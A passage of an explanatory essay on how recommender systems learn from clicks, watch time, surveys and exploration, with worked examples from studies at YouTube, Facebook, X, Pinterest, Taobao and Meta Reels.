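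In one experiment, researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. They randomly attached names to the recommendations to suggest the strangers' race and gender. To vary the pressure, they gave some participants five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, and others 15 minutes and a much less stressful clock.

Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone like themselves. Hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely, compared with a rate of about 18% for films that other people recommended. This gap between hurried and unhurried participants did not appear in a second experiment with 753 white men. The preference there was 0.5 points for hurried participants and 0.8 for unhurried ones, and neither was statistically significant.

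The researchers then trained separate rankers on the hurried and unhurried choices. In the first experiment, the ranker trained on hurried choices placed films recommended by people similar to the user 2.7 places higher than other films. The ranker trained on unhurried choices placed them about one place higher. In the second experiment, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9 places, even though the choices showed no clear bias.

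Sorting can magnify a small difference. Suppose a ranker predicts a 21% chance of a click for films recommended by people like the user and 20% for otherwise identical films. That one-point difference may be hard to detect among thousands of varied human choices, but if the ranker sorts by its predictions, it puts every film in the 21% group above every film in the 20% group.

Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They asked 662 American users how much they wanted to see each post by a person among the first 60 items in their News Feed. Posts that users wanted more tended to rank higher. But among posts they wanted equally, those by friends of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher than those by other friends. A study of 200 users in India found a gap of 1.11 places between posts by friends of the user's own religion and posts by other friends.

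In a smaller group of American users, friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. If Facebook's ranking learns from such reactions, it will learn a stronger preference for the user's own race than users express when asked.

Facebook's friend suggestions, called People You May Know, showed no detectable bias of this kind. Users said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, which fits the theory. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and for friend suggestions the researchers asked how familiar each person was rather than how much the user wanted to add them. The Facebook comparison is therefore only suggestive, and the film experiment is better evidence that hurry itself matters.

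People's slower choices can still favor their own group. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the new timeline contained fewer posts from political opponents. Many people seem to prefer their own political side even after thinking about it, whereas a preference for friends of their own race appears in their reactions but not in their ratings.

### Where clicks serve well

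The gap between what people engage with and what they value is clearest for political posts, especially angry ones. For tweets in general, people slightly preferred the engagement ranking, so we can't conclude that they dislike most of what they engage with. Even for political tweets, the gap is a modest 0.18 standard deviations. It matters because the same ranking picks posts for millions of people every day, and because hostile posts can affect more than the reader's enjoyment. In the toxicity experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts and comments that were less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

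The kind of engagement matters at least as much as the subject of the post. Likes and reposts are fairly good evidence that a post fits what someone cares about. Replies to strangers and clicks on a comment section are much worse evidence, because people also do these things out of anger or curiosity. A platform that treats every action alike, or gives the most weight to the most ambiguous ones, will learn less from its log than it could.

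Clicks should be the best guide to satisfaction when people have time to choose and little reason to click on something they dislike, as with songs in Music Lab. Even then, they may indicate enjoyment better than satisfaction on reflection. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the items that matched their actual wants, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

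## Can showing untested items recover the missing evidence?

A better measure of satisfaction doesn't help with items nobody has seen. Exploration, which means showing items of uncertain value to learn about them, does produce the missing evidence. But most untested items are worse than the ones they displace, so gathering this evidence usually means showing users worse results.

### Ways to choose what to test

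The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. For each visitor, the site shows a random item with a small probability, ε, and otherwise shows the item with the best record. If ε is 10% and there are ten items in the random draw, each gets about ten random showings per 1,000 visitors. Every item has some chance of being shown, so inverse propensity weighting no longer divides by zero. But the method wastes showings, because it keeps testing an item at the same rate even after hundreds of people have ignored it.

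Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, propose a version for search results that tests only pages without any recorded visits:

1. The search engine sorts the visited pages by popularity and shuffles the unvisited ones.
2. It fills the positions above position *k* with the most popular pages.
3. For each position from *k* down, it takes the next page from the shuffled list with probability *r*, and otherwise the next most popular page.

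They recommend setting *r* to 10% and *k* to 1 or 2. If *k* is 2, someone who searches for "Carnegie Mellon" still gets the university's homepage first.

Thompson sampling tests an item less as the evidence against it builds up. For each item, the software keeps a range of plausible values for the share of viewers who would be glad to see it. It draws one value at random from each range, shows the item with the highest draw, and updates that item's range after the viewer responds. Suppose item A is known to please 40% of its viewers, while for a new item every rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. The new item has a 60% chance of drawing a higher value than A. If its first five viewers are all disappointed, the chance falls to about 5%, and after ten it falls to about 0.4%. The chance never reaches zero, so a good item can recover from bad luck, unlike the borrowers in the earlier example,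 whom the lender gave up on after five loans.

Another approach adds a bonus to the scores of items that few people have seen. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe the formula that the image-sharing site Pinterest uses:

bonus = α / √(1 + β × impressions)

Impressions are the number of times the site has shown the item, α sets the size of the bonus, and β sets how quickly it shrinks. If β were 0.01, the bonus would halve after 300 impressions and fall to a tenth of its original size after 9,900.

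### What ten trials cost

In the two-slot example, 80 of every 100 visitors see the first slot and 20 see the second. A pleases 40% of its viewers and B pleases 20%, so the page pleases 36 of every 100 visitors when A is on top. Suppose the site can measure satisfaction directly and gives each of ten untested items the second slot for 100 visitors. Nine of them please nobody. The tenth would get clicks from 70% of the people who see it, and 90% of those people would be glad.

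| Order on the page | Glad visitors per 100 |
|---|---|
| A first, B second | 36.0 |
| A first, a bad item second | 32.0 |
| A first, the good item second | 44.6 |
| The good item first, A second | 58.4 |

The trials of the nine bad items lose four glad visitors each, or 36 in total, and the good item's trial adds 8.6. The page therefore has about 27 fewer glad visitors than the 360 it would otherwise have had. Putting the good item first and A second then adds 22.4 glad visitors per 100, so the site makes up the loss after about 122 more visitors.

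Testing items in the top slot would be faster because four times as many people would see each one. But a bad item there would push A down to the second slot and reduce the number of glad visitors by 28 per 100 instead of four. That is seven times the loss for four times the evidence, which is a good reason to run trials lower on the page.

The result depends heavily on how common good items are. If only one untested item in 1,000 were this good, testing all 1,000 would mean nearly 4,000 fewer glad visitors, and the site would then need about 17,800 more visitors to make up the loss. A song might still be worth recommending by then, but a news story probably wouldn't be. In simulations by Pandey and colleagues, random promotion similarly helped more when pages lasted longer.

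### A live test with jokes

To judge whether exploration is worth its cost, Pandey and colleagues use a measure they call quality-per-click. It is the average quality of the pages people visit over a long period:

quality-per-click = Σ (visits to a page × its quality) / Σ visits

Finding a good page sooner raises the average quality of the pages people visit, and sending people to bad pages lowers it. In simulations with 10,000 pages, showing unvisited pages in about one in ten positions achieved most of the possible benefit. Showing them made little difference when the average page got 1,000 visits a day, because people found the good pages anyway.

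The team also ran a live test on a website of jokes and quotations, many of which were not meant to be funny. Over 45 days, 962 volunteers visited the site and could vote on whether each item was funny. The researchers kept the site at 1,000 items by replacing each expired item with another of similar quality. They randomly divided the visitors into two groups and ranked the items for each group by the number of funny votes from that group. For one group, the site also placed items that nobody had viewed just below rank 20, in random order.

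The researchers compared the groups over the last 15 days, when all the original items had expired. The share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the group that saw untested items, which is a large gain from a change that didn't alter the top 20 places. People voted on items they had opened, so the votes are better evidence of satisfaction than clicks.

However, the experiment ran each method only once, and Music Lab showed how much chance can affect which items rise. The comparison list also ranked jokes entirely by votes, so a new joke could rise only after someone scrolled down and found it, as with a new page in Cho and Roy's model. Large platforms can estimate a new item's appeal from its content, so exploration should help less there.

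### Long-term tests on large platforms

An ordinary A/B test hides much of the benefit of exploration, because both groups of users benefit from its discoveries. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this problem on a short-video platform with billions of users by dividing up the videos as well as the users. One group saw one set of videos under the normal ranking. Another group saw a different set, with some slots reserved for videos that were new or had few viewers. A video lost access to those slots once it had received enough positive responses, and the researchers counted only the responses it got afterwards.

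With exploration, 48% more videos got at least 10,000 positive responses within three months, 51% more got at least a million, and 54% more got at least ten million. The normal ranking had therefore been missing future hits as well as niche videos. Creators whose videos got the extra exposure also made more videos that succeeded, so the gap between the groups widened over time.

To find out whether a larger selection made users happier, the team hid a random part of the catalog from some users for four weeks. The number of "satisfied daily active users", based on predicted answers to satisfaction surveys, fell further the longer the experiment ran and the more videos the team hid. But hiding videos at random removes established favorites along with obscure ones, so the drop is only indirect evidence that new discoveries make people happier.

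In a third test, the platform's ranker used a form of Thompson sampling for 0.3% of traffic over six weeks. This made it more likely to try a video when the pairing of user and video was unlike those in its training data. Positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied users also rose. Such a small share of traffic could hardly have enlarged the catalog much. Su and colleagues instead suggest that users discovered new interests and that people like fresh material in short videos. If so, exploration may sometimes benefit the users in the trials.

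Pinterest measured the value of new content by withholding it from some users for a long period. The comparison group could see new content but lost an equal amount of other content at random, which kept the two selections the same size. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that better long-term retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploration. The gain in successful sessions from new content was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere. Some of that increase may be due to better content or other changes to the site. Pinterest also defines successful sessions by engagement.

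Pinterest also reduced the need for exploration by improving its predictions. Its models had underrated new items because they relied on records of past engagement, which new items lack. Engineers randomly hid parts of those records during training, which made the models rely more on the items' content. Pinterest also stops testing an item when even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate is too low. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) reports a live test in which a platform widened the range of items it could recommend while using fewer trial showings, and user satisfaction metrics rose.

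A test on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao was much less favorable to random exploration. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, added random items from categories users had not seen recently to the candidates for their video feeds. The number of new categories users encountered rose by 0.12% and total video views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant.

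Saving high-scoring videos for later worked better. Taobao's ranker scores hundreds of videos at a time but has room to show only a few, so the team kept the high-scoring ones that weren't shown and made them candidates again over the next 30 days. People encountered 3.47% more new categories and watched 2.62% more videos to the end. These videos resemble the scientists in Merton's 41st chair, since they were rated highly but there was no room for them. The method therefore can't help a good video that the ranker wrongly gave a low score. It also didn't help the least active users, who had few saved videos.

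The random items in that test still had to get past the ranker, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if Taobao had guaranteed them a place. Fan and colleagues found that the ranker's predictions were about 15% too high for categories that were new to a user, compared with 4% for familiar ones. At Pinterest, predictions were too low for items that were new to the whole site. A company therefore needs to check whether its own ranker predicts too high or too low before deciding which items need extra help.

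### Making use of a little randomness

Data from exploration are still uneven, because most systems show promising items more often than unpromising ones. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) corrects for this with a form of inverse propensity weighting, based on how likely the system was to recommend a given item to a given user at the time. The system sets these probabilities, so they don't have to be estimated the way users' attention does.

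The standard version requires every item to have some chance of being recommended at every step, which is impossible if a system never recommends the same item to someone twice. The new method requires each item to have had some chance of being recommended to each user at some point, and assumes that the user's response would have been the same at any time. In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it reduced the average squared prediction error from 2.001 to 1.818, compared with 1.896 for the best earlier correction.

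This correction gets more out of exploration but still depends on some randomness, even though the paper presents it as a way to break feedback loops without random recommendations. In that simulation, an item outside a user's top 100 was a tenth as likely to be picked as one inside it. About 900 items were outside the top 100, so together they received almost half the picks. In other simulations by Krauth and colleagues, data from purely random recommendations usually gave better predictions than the corrected data.

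Random changes can also reveal whether a feedback loop exists. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a small amount of random noise to a system's predictions and checking whether it affects the next round of predictions. Suppose a search engine raises the scores of a random half of its results by 0.1 and lowers the others by 0.1. Because the halves were chosen at random, this change is the only systematic difference between them. If the first half's scores are 0.04 higher on average the next day, then a fifth of the added difference of 0.2 has come back through the loop.

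If that fraction is one-fifth, a single push of 0.1 becomes 0.02 the next day and 0.004 the day after, so it soon fades. If the fraction were above 1, the push would grow, as in a Matthew effect. Engineers can measure the feedback without knowing how it happens, which is useful when many systems feed into each other. Wager and colleagues tried the method on about 100,000 records from a search engine, but they added the feedback to old logs themselves. The method recovered the feedback's approximate shape, so the test shows that such loops can be detected, but not how strong they are in practice. Changes this small also won't bring an item up from the bottom of the list.

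### Changing the mix of items

A platform can also weaken a loop by showing less of what it has shown too much. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies users whose likes and dislikes grow slightly stronger as they see more recommendations. It proves that, in a common type of recommender, the system's estimate of such a user's preferences keeps getting more extreme instead of stabilizing. In simulations, the system found objectionable items for users inclined to like them and recommended those items more and more, even when they made up only 0.1% of the catalog.

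Kalimeris and colleagues then ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They chose users who, in a week, saw videos of which more than a quarter probably contained borderline nudity. For 37,000 of these users, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and it left the ranking unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions with videos rose by up to 2%. The old ranking had therefore been showing these users too many of them, even by the standard of engagement. But the experiment did not measure satisfaction, and it demoted one kind of content rather than testing unknown items.

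To test whether such changes last, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach simulated 50 rounds of recommendations and retraining in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, using data on films, music and shopping. They tried two ways of reordering the recommendations. One moved less popular items up the list, and the other matched the mix of popular and obscure items to each user's past choices. Both could reduce popularity bias throughout the simulation, but only when the researchers gave them a lot of weight, and the effects were often small when there were few ratings per item.

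The simulated users picked at random from 30 recommendations and gave whatever they picked about four stars out of five, so a bad item would have done as well as a good one. The results suggest that a site can keep giving obscure items more exposure without the effect wearing off, but they can't show whether the items deserve it.

### Who pays and what gets found

The visitors who see the untested items are often not the ones who benefit. In the two-slot example, the trials leave about 27 fewer visitors out of 1,000 glad, and the gains go to people who arrive later. That seems fair if everyone sees some trials and benefits from others, as regular users of a large site probably do. It is harder to justify if some people get many more trials than others. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) found, in data on films and music, that more exploration stopped helping people beyond a point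 that varied from user to user.

New users may gain the least from exploration. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) used a language model in place of real users to compare lists of recommendations. The model chose the more exploratory lists in 61% to 73% of cases when it had long user histories, but the less exploratory ones in 52% to 62% when the histories were short. Without real users' judgments this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Taobao's finding that its method helped active users most.

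Rare tastes are also hard to find. Suppose an item would delight one person in 100 and bore everyone else. If 20 random people see it, there is an 82% chance that none of them will like it. For a 95% chance of reaching at least one person who does, about 300 people would have to see it. In the second slot, that would take 1,500 visitors and leave nearly 60 fewer visitors glad. Choosing viewers with similar tastes would require far fewer visitors, but it depends on the system's guess about who might like the item, and that guess may have been wrong in the first place.

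Exploration also finds the items that score best on whatever the site measures, which may not be the ones that satisfy visitors. Suppose one of the nine bad items has a misleading headline. 80% of the people who see it click, but only 10% of those who click are glad they did. A site that scored the trials by clicks would put this item first and the good one second. Clicks would rise from 52 to 78 per 100 visitors, while the number of glad visitors would fall from 36 to 19.

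Measuring satisfaction would avoid that mistake, but it would make the trials longer. The good item gets 14 clicks per 100 visitors in the second slot, so if only 2% of the people who clicked answered a survey, the site would need about 3,600 visitors to collect ten answers. Running a bad item for that long would reduce the number of glad visitors by about 143 instead of four.

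## Do other measures of satisfaction solve the problem?

Because survey answers are scarce, companies that stopped trusting clicks have usually measured other behavior instead, such as viewing time and comments. Several now also use the few answers they get to train models that predict how everyone else would have answered.

### Watch time on YouTube

YouTube changed its measure from clicks to watch time in 2012 because people often clicked on a video and then abandoned it. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a post for video makers, YouTube admitted that its suggestions had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, sometimes with cleavage in the thumbnail. It now favored videos that would lengthen a person's whole visit, including time spent on later videos. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier. It also wanted to grow, at a time when the average household watched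 several hours of television a day.

YouTube wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views fell by 20% immediately after it began using watch time, while viewing time rose. Losing some of those views probably hurt no one. The post gives the example of someone looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on one video after another of fans talking in their bedrooms before finding footage of the match. Counting clicks gives all those videos equal credit, while watch time gives most of the credit to the match footage. In October 2012, YouTube extended the use of watch time to its search results.

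Watch time was also a flawed measure of satisfaction. According to Fortune (2019), critics inside and outside the company said it rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. The 2021 post also concedes that some watch time is worth less than the rest, and its author admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

Adding viewing times to the earlier example shows both the improvement and the failure. As before, 80% of the people who click on A are glad they did, compared with a third of those who click on B, which has a misleading headline. D is a new video that people find hard to turn off, and only a quarter of those who click on it are glad they did. The viewing times are invented, and the table assumes that glad and regretful viewers watch for equally long.

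| Per 100 people who see the item | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Minutes watched per click | 4 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Total minutes watched | 200 | 30 | 360 |
| Glad viewers | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Minutes watched by glad viewers | 160 | 10 | 90 |

Clicks put B first. Watch time moves B to the bottom, but it puts D first, which pleases the fewest people of the three.

YouTube's remedy was "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos that get four or five. This measure, shown in the bottom row of the table, puts A first, but it still rewards length. If people watched D for 20 minutes per click instead of nine, D would have 200 valued minutes to A's 160, although three-quarters of its viewers would still regret watching it.

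### Comments and reactions on Facebook

Facebook had also tried viewing time. In *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing*, Blank and Xu (2016) explained that people wanted to see some stories they would never like or comment on, such as articles about serious events. The company therefore began predicting how long people would spend reading. Less than two years later, it gave comments a much larger role.

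In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then the head of News Feed, announced that Facebook would favor posts likely to start conversations between friends, such as a request for advice. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Internal documents revealed another motive, as Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared people might eventually leave.

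Facebook tracked its success with a points system. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. The points also depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

The change mostly met the company's own goals. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

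But arguments produce comments too. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of his own company's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

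BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change, so Peretti had a reason to complain, but Facebook's data scientists agreed that the new ranking was having unhealthy effects on politics and news. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to raise its share of negative posts from half to 80%. The party's shift is an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which people adapt to the measure.

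The evidence on users' satisfaction is mixed. In the summer of 2018, many people told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had declined. Yet experiments found little difference between users with the new ranking and a group that kept the old one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal test in which the change raised the number of highly satisfied users by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. But these comparisons, like other A/B tests, may miss much of the harm, because the angrier posts that publishers and political parties wrote for the new ranking could also reach people who still had the old one.

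Facebook's staff found a partial remedy. The ranking gave extra weight to posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Removing that weight for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in the spring of 2020. Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other subjects if that meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", so he was judging the change by the same points-based measure it was meant to correct. In 2021, Facebook went further with political posts and stopped using predicted comments or shares to promote them.

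### Reading time on X

X has had similar trouble with replies, and it changed how much they count in its ranking after finding that they promoted posts that provoke anger. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, announced two models that rely on attention instead. One better predicts how long a user will view a post, and the other looks for candidate posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that X already predicted viewing time, so the company is refining an existing signal.

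The two models may favor different posts. Suppose 90% of readers finish a short post that takes 15 seconds to read, and 30% finish a long one that takes 150 seconds. If the rest leave the long one after 50 seconds on average, it gets about 80 seconds per reader, over five times as much as the short one. The long post then ranks higher by total time, and the short one by the share of readers who finish. Using both measures could stop X from rewarding posts just for being long, but a heated argument or a false story can score well on both. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not said how much the new predictions count compared with likes and replies, or whether every user has them.

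Musk also said that time spent on X was reaching new highs almost every day. Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) reports that an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz supports the general trend. The average time American users spent on X rose by nearly 40%, while time on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok barely changed. The rise began around July, before the announcement, so the new models cannot explain all of it. The analyst considered the soccer World Cup, world events and the American elections as possible causes, and did not rule out a problem with the data.

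In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions are a good sign if more people also choose to visit. X's active user count was fairly stable for most of this period, then daily users rose by about 8% in November. The rise is mildly encouraging, but it came during an election month, and nobody has published evidence on whether people were happier to have seen the posts.

### From a survey to a score

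To rank by survey answers, a company has to turn a few thousand of them into predictions for every user and every item. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, describes the whole process for a large video feed. The survey asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. It could appear after any recommended video, including one the person had skipped. Surveying only people who watched to the end would mostly reach those who liked the video.

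Some people are much more willing to answer surveys than others. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 keen users, of whom 80% are satisfied, and 1,000 casual users, of whom 40% are, so that 60% are satisfied overall. If 10% of the keen users answer but only 1% of the casual ones do, the company gets 84 satisfied answers out of 110, or 76%. The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting, using the chance of answering instead of the chance of being seen. Each keen user's answer then counts as 10 and each casual user's as 100, which brings the estimate back to 60%. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version at TikTok in which a separate model estimates the chance that a person will answer. One of the model's most useful inputs is how many surveys the person has answered before.

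Next, engineers train a model to predict the answers. Bakhshi and colleagues used a simple model that estimates the probability of a positive answer from the ranker's existing predictions, the person's past behavior and the content of the video. They left out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data to test its model.

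Finally, the prediction changes the video's score. Write *p* for the predicted chance of a positive answer. In Bakhshi and colleagues' system,

- if *p* is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount, α
- if *p* is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise the score stays the same

Here α and β are numbers that the engineers choose. They set the upper cutoff so that about 80% of the promoted videos would get a positive answer. For the lower cutoff, they aim for only 60% negative answers among the demoted videos, so they accept that up to two in five demotions may be mistakes.

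In a 14-day experiment, the new scores raised sessions per user by 0.03% and reduced reports of bad content by 1.4% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. After TikTok launched a system that aims to predict dislike and discomfort, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, according to Yu and colleagues. These changes are small, but all are consistent with greater satisfaction, and they were measured in users' behavior rather than in the surveys that trained the models.

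One reason for the small effects is that survey answers are hard to predict. A platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If both follow bell curves, videos whose predicted answers are two standard deviations above average will get actual answers that are, on average, only 0.4 standard deviations above average. The predictions are still useful for ranking, but they are a poor guide to how a given person will feel about a given video.

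### What Meta's figures for Reels measure

The most widely reported success of this approach is on Facebook Reels, Meta's feed of short videos. Meta's original account, *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), gives two figures, 48.3% and more than 70%, that measure different things. The trade publication Social Media Today presented them as a single improvement, writing that surveys had raised the feed's alignment with users' true interests from the first figure to the second.

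Each day, Meta asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from one to five. It converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. Before this, the company inferred people's interests from rules of thumb.

| How well each method predicted the answers | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
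| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The 48.3% is the precision of the old rules, so when they predicted that a video would match someone's interests, they were right slightly less than half the time. The figure above 70% is the new model's accuracy, which also counts correct predictions that a video would not match. Compared with the old rules on the same measures, the new model gained about 15 points in precision and 12 in accuracy.

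These figures are enough to work out roughly what happened to every 1,000 videos in the test.

| Per 1,000 surveyed videos | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a match, and it matched | 178 | 260 |
| Predicted a match, but it didn't | 191 | 151 |
| Missed a match | 215 | 133 |
| Correctly predicted no match | 416 | 456 |

About 393 of the 1,000 videos matched the viewer's interests. A rule that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, more often than the old rules. The survey model is clearly better than that, but it still misses a third of the matches.

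These numbers don't measure how many of the videos in their feeds people liked after the change. Meta tested that separately on more than ten million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If the 5.4% is a relative increase and about 39% of ratings had been high, people got roughly two more well-matched videos in every 100. This is a useful improvement for a feed of that size, but much smaller than a jump from 48.3% to over 70%.

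The higher ratings also came from the question whose answers the model had learned to predict, so they aren't an independent test of satisfaction. People can find a video interesting and still feel that it wasted their time. Bakhshi and colleagues found that how likely people said they were to return had a correlation of 0.58 with their answers about interest and 0.63 with their answers about whether a video was worth their time. The questions overlap, but a company's choice between them affects which kind of satisfaction it pursues.

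That choice may not favor the user. Of the three questions, only the one about returning raised the accuracy of predicting who would come back the next day, from 78% to 83%, so a company that wants people to return has a reason to prefer it. But a user may expect to watch more celebrity gossip tomorrow and wish she wouldn't.

### The answers a company never gets

Survey answers are themselves selective labels. A company learns how someone felt about a video only if three things happen:

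P(answer recorded) = P(video shown) × P(survey shown) × P(person answers)

The company controls the middle term and can randomize it, but the other two terms cause the same problems as before. The survey model still has to estimate satisfaction with unshown videos using data from videos that people saw. Meta reports that its model helped bring more niche videos into people's feeds, and it uses the model both to find candidate videos and to rank them. This can help people find good videos that resemble highly rated ones, but exploration is still needed for unfamiliar videos.

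Weighting for non-response can also fail as it did for the heart patients, when the records left out the doctors' reasons for testing. Suppose 10,000 users have the same age, location and past behavior, and a video pleased half of them and annoyed the other half. If 4% of the annoyed users answer the survey and only 2% of the pleased ones do, the company gets 200 negative answers and 100 positive ones. Weights based on those records are the same for both groups, so the estimate stays at 33% instead of 50%.

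The wording of the question matters too. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said people rarely chose anything but the top two options on five-point scales. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" set a low standard, and the answers did little to separate good posts from excellent ones. For this reason, YouTube once offered mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

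Companies can also use feedback that people volunteer. Meta found that people sometimes like a Facebook post and then press a button to see fewer similar posts, which is direct evidence that a like can be misleading. But on most platforms, only a few percent of users use such controls, and they are unlikely to be typical. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so if they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left it on if it was the default.

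### Short-term engagement and retention

Cunningham and colleagues' paper came out of a day-long workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. It combines their experience with public and leaked documents, so readers can't check all of the evidence. Several authors also worked for the companies concerned. But the paper describes what platforms have learned from experiments that they seldom publish.

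The paper reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more people on a platform than chronological order does. Twitter users who had kept a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Participants also thought that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were better signs that someone would stay.

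Maximizing short-term engagement can reduce later use of a platform. Platforms give each item quality scores, such as a prediction that it is clickbait, and use them to rank bad items lower. Two long experiments show the effects of this.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed many quality scores for some users | Posts seen rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
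| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in a comparison group after three months |

Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing. A team that relied on such a test would probably have rejected YouTube's change and approved removing Facebook's quality scores, and each decision would have reduced activity on the platform in the long run. This suggests that platforms sometimes show people worse items than would be best even for their own business.

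A company can't use retention to choose which post to show, but survey predictions and quality scores can help. Several platforms at the workshop said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though other models had not. In 2024 there was no clear public evidence on whether ranking by survey answers improved retention. Meta's two accounts now provide some evidence, although Bakhshi and colleagues caution that their 14-day experiment can't establish long-term value for users.

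People may also keep returning to a service that gives them very little, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes barely affect people's overall satisfaction with a platform, and that even large changes usually shift well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Companies can measure retention well, but they will therefore often be unable to tell whether a change that improved it also improved people's lives.

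### Feeds ranked by chosen values

Users could instead state what they care about. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people rank their X feeds by the same 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues studied. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software adds up the weighted ratings, much as X does with its predictions of users' actions.

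Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, power a weight of −0.5 and everything else a weight of 0. A post that scores 4 for caring and 0 for power gets 4 points. One that scores 5 for caring and 6 for power gets 5 − 3 = 2 points, so it ranks lower.

The team tested whether people could recognize the results. In the first experiment, 141 participants saw X's ranking next to one based on a value important to them. They picked the right feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight later recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. It seems people can noticeably steer a feed toward one value but have trouble seeing the effect of several at once.

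When people could change all 19 weights, the new ranking put two posts in the same order as the old one only about 53% of the time, little better than chance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values that users want to see. That is plausible, but any ranking that ignored engagement might also differ greatly from X's. The participants never said whether they were happier with the new feeds, and recognizing a feed full of posts about caring doesn't mean they were glad to have read it.

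The software also chose only from posts that X had already put in the participants' "For You" feeds, so the available posts had already been selected for engagement. People rarely use existing controls, which suggests that few would adjust 19 sliders on a real platform. The system could infer the weights from people's behavior, but that would again mean guessing what they value from what they do.

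### When people rate flattery highly

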